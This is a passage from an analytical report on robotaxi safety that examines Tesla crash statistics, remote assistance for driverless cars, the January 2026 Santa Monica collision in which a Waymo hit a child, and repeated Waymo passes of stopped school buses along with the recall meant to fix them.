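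Tesla's customers, who supervise their own cars, provide another comparison. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the latest North American figure as one major collision per 6 million miles with FSD (Supervised). That average includes a lot of highway driving, so the earlier figure for local streets, 0.597 major collisions per million miles, is a better match for a city taxi. At that rate, 3.1 million miles would produce about 1.9 major collisions. If the customers were preventing 95 percent of the collisions their cars would otherwise have had, one might expect the driverless cars to have had 20 times as many, or about 37. Other drivers surely caused some of the customers' collisions, and the factor of 20 does not apply to those. But even if it applied to only a tenth of the customers' collisions, the driverless cars should have had about five.

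They had no airbag deployments. So either customers rescue a much smaller share of the relevant failures than that, or the robotaxis have an easier job or better software than the customers' cars. The second explanation is very plausible, because Tesla chooses where and when its robotaxis run, and a sensible company would first remove its monitors on the streets where the car has needed them least. BGR also describes the robotaxi in the January video as slower and more deliberate than Waymo's cars, especially at junctions.

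The rules for attributing a crash differ too. Tesla attributes a customer's collision to its system only if the system was active within five seconds before impact, while the federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control eight seconds before impact, Tesla's statistics treat the crash as manual driving. A driverless car has no driver to take control, so a longer window would make the comparison fairer. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has publicly asked whether NHTSA has evaluated the shorter window.

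A developer could remove most of these confounders by randomly assigning monitors to some of a group of identical cars driving the same streets in the same weeks. Crashes that set off an airbag would be too rare to compare quickly, but minor contacts and hard braking would be common enough. The developer would also have to count the monitors' genuine rescues. It could then check whether those rescues plus the crashes in monitored cars added up to the crashes in unmonitored cars.

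### Help that the car asks for

Cars without a human monitor can still get help from remote assistants. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies about these workers, and all seven refused to disclose how often they help, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report treats this as a reason to doubt how autonomous the cars are, but whether it is one depends on the kind of help the workers give.

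Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is more than 40 cars per assistant, so they cannot watch every road for children. They answer questions ranging from whether the cabin is clean to whether the car may pass an emergency vehicle. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* reports that a typical exchange lasts a few seconds and that the car has usually solved the problem before the assistant replies.

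Remote assistance doesn't help with a hazard the car has not noticed. The software in Tempe had no reason to request help until 1.2 seconds before impact. Waymo reports a connection delay of 250 milliseconds to assistants in the Philippines and 150 milliseconds to those in the United States. These delays hardly matter when a car is stationary, but at 25 miles per hour it travels 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds, before the assistant has begun to react.

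Tesla's remote staff can do more. According to a company letter described in Independent en Español's *Tesla reconoció que, en “raras ocasiones”, sus robotaxis pueden ser manejados*, they may take direct control once the car has slowed to about 2 miles per hour and may then drive it at up to 10. Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position. Because of these speed limits, remote control can't replace a safety driver, who has to act while the car is travelling at full speed.

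Remote driving has also caused crashes. UA.News lists five Tesla collisions after a remote operator took control. In one, the operator drove onto a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour after the on-board monitor could not get the car moving. In another, the car hit a parked SUV at 0.4 miles per hour. Waymo told Markey that it had never used remote driving on the road.

Remote assistants can also give bad advice. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore a dangerous suggestion, but the NTSB found that a Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The simple rescue model leaves out such errors because, in that model, a human can only reduce the number of crashes.

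Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, thinks companies hide how often their cars get remote help because it would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are", as quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. Tesla says it withholds the figures because they are trade secrets. Cummings is right that frequent requests would show that a car can't complete its trips without people. They would not show that the car is dangerous, since it may be set to request help even in situations it could handle, just as a cautious safety driver may take over unnecessarily. A car that never requested help could be very capable, or it could be very bad at recognizing when it needs help.

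Staffing levels don't show how often the cars request help either. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 300 miles for every hour that an assistant was on duty. Since most exchanges take seconds, 70 assistants could handle a request every few miles or be idle for most of their shifts.

The companies could report requests for help per thousand miles by type, and how often the answer changed what the car did. The most useful data for safety would be how often the car was still moving in traffic when it requested help, and what it would have done without a reply. If it would have stopped safely every time, the assistants are only keeping the service running. But the car still depends on a human backup for safety if it would sometimes have driven on into danger, even though nobody is watching the road.

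## How a car should be judged when a child steps into the road

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board to take over hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit her harder. Critics say a careful driver would have been going more slowly before she appeared. Both could be right, because Waymo judges the driving from the moment she appeared, while the critics also judge what came before.

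### The collision in Santa Monica

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, then turned left and drove up 24th Street at 17 miles per hour. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front, a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV. The car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

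The day was clear and the road was dry. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15-mph stretch of the school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) says first responders examined the girl and, according to police, reported no injuries. Waymo later told NHTSA that she had minor injuries, and the NTSB says she did not need medical transport. KQED reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child.

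NHTSA opened investigation PE26001 on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It will also examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 cars with the same generation of driving system.

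Neither agency is known to have reached a conclusion. When the NTSB released its preliminary report on 3 March 2026, it was still investigating every aspect of the crash. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the collision but gives no findings.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. It estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a collision at 14 miles per hour carries more than five times as much energy as one at 6.

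The estimate comes from a reference driver model, a mathematical model of how a human driver responds. Waymo uses this model as a standard for its car. In its post, Waymo describes the model as peer-reviewed but does not name it. Koopman thinks it is something like NIEON, the model in Waymo's collision avoidance tests.

A model of this kind starts from the moment the driver could first notice the conflict, in this case when the girl came out from between the vehicles. The simulated driver holds the same speed for a set response time and then brakes. The impact speed is the car's speed when it reaches her. Waymo's 2020 models for replaying takeovers, which it calibrated on real crashes and near-crashes, worked in much the same way.

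Waymo's post gives neither the response time nor the braking rate behind its figure of 14 miles per hour, but the published speeds allow a rough estimate of how much later the human starts braking. If both brake at 8 metres per second per second, as in the earlier example of a child behind a van, the car needs about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 miles per hour to 6. The human, who slows only to 14, brakes for about 1.2 metres. The human therefore starts braking about 2 metres later, which at 17 miles per hour is about a quarter of a second. With gentler braking, at 6 metres per second per second, the difference is about a third of a second.

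A computer would quite plausibly respond a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive person, so Waymo's figure looks reasonable. But the figure is sensitive to the person's response time. Braking a tenth of a second earlier would lower the impact speed to about 12 miles per hour, and braking a tenth of a second later would raise it to about 16. Attentive people's response times surely differ by more than that, so a range of impact speeds would describe them better than one number.

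Peer review can't settle this, because reviewers assess the model's general method, not the measurements Waymo put into it for this collision. The most direct way to validate the model would be to compare its response times with those of real drivers in recorded conflicts where someone emerged from behind a vehicle. An investigator with the car's data could then rerun the Santa Monica estimate with different assumptions about when the girl became visible and see how much the result changes.

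### The speed the model takes for granted

However good the model is, it assumes that the human approaches at the same speed as the car. The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that the car responds in half a second and the human a quarter of a second later, and that both brake at 8 metres per second per second. With these values, the girl must have appeared about 7 metres ahead for the car to hit her at 6 miles per hour. The table uses that distance throughout.

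| Approach speed | The car hits her at | The attentive human hits her at |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, the limit where the collision happened | 23 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph, the car's actual speed | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph, the limit 40 feet earlier | stops in time | 8 mph |
| 12 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

A person who had slowed to 12 miles per hour would have stopped about a metre short of the girl, despite reacting more slowly than the car. The car would have stopped in time from about 16 miles per hour. A person driving at the limit of 25 would have hit her before braking. Assuming that the human drives at the car's speed therefore makes the car look better than it should if careful people pass a school queue at 12 miles per hour, and worse than it should if they pass it at 25.

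These figures are rough and are calculated as if the girl were standing still. She came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. A car that arrived a few tenths of a second later might have missed her without stopping.

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that the car should be compared with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks already apparent. He considers a child coming out between vehicles during school drop-off an ordinary event that such a driver would allow for. He accepts that reaction models are useful but says they leave out whether the car should have been more cautious before the child became visible.

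Koopman makes the same argument about a collision six days earlier, in which a robotaxi run by Zoox, another self-driving car company, hit a parked car's door as its driver opened it. Zoox said contact was unavoidable. Koopman replies that a careful driver who saw somebody had just parked on a busy shopping street might have slowed or moved over before the door opened.

Waymo's best reply starts with the car's speed. Koopman contrasts a careful human with a robot that drives at the speed limit until it sees a collision coming, but this car was going 8 miles per hour below the limit and reacted as soon as the girl appeared. Waymo could add that some lower speed would have prevented almost any collision of this kind, so a critic who chooses the speed afterwards can fault almost any driver. Its fleet has also had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would be expected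 to have over the same distance, which would be surprising if its cars were generally careless around pedestrians.

The point about hindsight is good in general, but it is weaker here because the warning signs were there before the girl appeared. It was drop-off time, other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and the car had just stopped in front of the school. A limit of 15 miles per hour had applied seconds earlier. Koopman seems right that a fair standard has to include how the car drove as it approached. The Waymo may still have met that standard, since it had slowed to 17 miles per hour because of the queue, which is at least the kind of thing he asks for.

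Santa Monica police said the girl entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, which may well affect legal responsibility but doesn't settle how the car should be judged. Koopman points out in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that a car can drive unsafely without being to blame for a crash. If one car is often hit through other people's mistakes and another avoids those collisions, the second is safer even if neither is ever at fault. He would track blame separately and have independent reviewers assign it, because companies have a strong incentive to find somebody else responsible.

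### What would decide between the two standards

To apply Waymo's standard, an investigator needs to know when the girl became visible, when the car began to brake and how hard it braked. The car's video and logs should show all three. The car passes if the simulated human driver, over the plausible range of response times, hits her at a higher speed than the car did.

Koopman's standard also needs a figure for how fast a careful driver would have approached. An investigator could measure the speeds of human drivers on that street at drop-off time, on mornings with a similar queue, but would still have to decide whether "careful" means the typical driver or, say, the slowest quarter. If most drivers pass the queue at 20 miles per hour and the slowest quarter at 12 or less, the Waymo would meet the standard under the first definition but not the second. The investigator could answer the objection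 about hindsight by choosing the definition before looking at the car's speed.

The most revealing evidence may be the speed the car was planning to reach. It had recently turned from a stop sign, so it may have been accelerating through 17 miles per hour on its way to 25. In that case, it was going slowly only because of where the girl crossed, and it would have been going much faster when it reached her if she had come out further up the street. If the car was planning to stay at 17 because of the queue or the children, it was driving cautiously, and we would still have to judge whether 17 was slow enough.

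Investigators also need the car's speed before it left the 15-mile-per-hour stretch. It could have legally sped up from 15 to 17 within a few metres of leaving. But if it was already doing 17 before the limit changed, it was speeding in a school zone, and the reaction model would not have shown that.

NHTSA has asked Waymo for much of this. It requested video from 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's speed, its planned path and the movements it predicted for other people. It also asked how Waymo's cars recognise school zones and groups of children, and how often they have driven through school zones. The public copy of Waymo's reply reproduces these questions but omits the answers, so outsiders can't yet apply either standard properly.

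### Driving past a stopped school bus

People can disagree about how slowly the car in Santa Monica should have gone, but the law on passing a stopped school bus leaves much less room for disagreement. Texas requires drivers to stop for a bus that is showing its stop signals and to remain stopped, even if they cannot see a child or every child is already on the pavement.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven around stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it and down its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and thought there had probably been other such incidents, given that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

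Most of the known cases come from Austin, Texas, where the school district's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. By late November the district had documented 19 violations. In one case, according to a letter from the district quoted by Michigan Public (2025), a Waymo car drove past "while the student was still in the road". The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school, and Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would in an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

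Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a feature meant to keep the company's cars from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on to clear the road, because its software classified the car as being in the bus's way.

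Waymo reported that no collisions resulted and that the cars' sensors remained fully able to detect people as they passed the buses. Like Waymo's claim about Santa Monica, this is a claim about reactions, and it has the same weakness, because a child who walks out from in front of a bus is hidden until the last moment. With the response time and braking assumed above, a car passing at 5 miles per hour could stop within about 1.4 metres, but at 20 miles per hour it would need about 9.5 metres. An engineer who added a simulated child to the logs could therefore rank the drives by how dangerous they were. The law treats all of them as violations, so it does not rely on each driver to judge what speed is safe.

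The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the passes were safe. By the rule of three, 25 passes without a collision are consistent with a rate of hitting a child as high as about one pass in eight. The real rate is almost certainly far lower, because most passes happen when no child is in the way. But even if one pass in 500 ended in a collision, there would be a 95 percent chance of completing 25 without one. A reference driver model doesn't help in judging passes when no child is in the road, because there is no conflict to measure.

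### Whether the recall worked

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October 2025, and the company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the update.

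Violations continued in 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January and prompted a remote assistant to check whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes a further incident on 25 March, while children were boarding, which the NTSB added to its investigation.

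The January case suggests that the recall could have fixed the fault it described without removing the danger to children. The original fault caused a stopped car's software to predict that the car was in the way. In January, the software could not confidently identify what the car's sensors had detected, and a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Repairing the software's predictions would not prevent that kind of error, which puts children in the same danger.

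On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing, says NHTSA closed its earlier investigation in favour of the query and kept the total number of incidents confidential.

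Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after the update, so it did not end the violations. It is harder to tell whether the update reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, while the period since then covers most of a school year and many more miles. Suppose there were 10 violations in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 18 weeks of school. Most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by a quarter.

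Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the claim is Waymo's own and the period includes the summer holidays. Citations also miss some violations. In the first incident that Waymo traced to the fault, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then went past the bus. Waymo found this incident through its own monitoring, and it led to no citation.

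The comparison with human drivers is disputed too. Waymo has said it is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than people are, while Koopman says the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse. Resolving this requires knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered and how many they passed, and the same two figures for human drivers on the same routes. Bus cameras could provide the figures for human drivers, and Waymo's logs those for its cars before and after the update. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.
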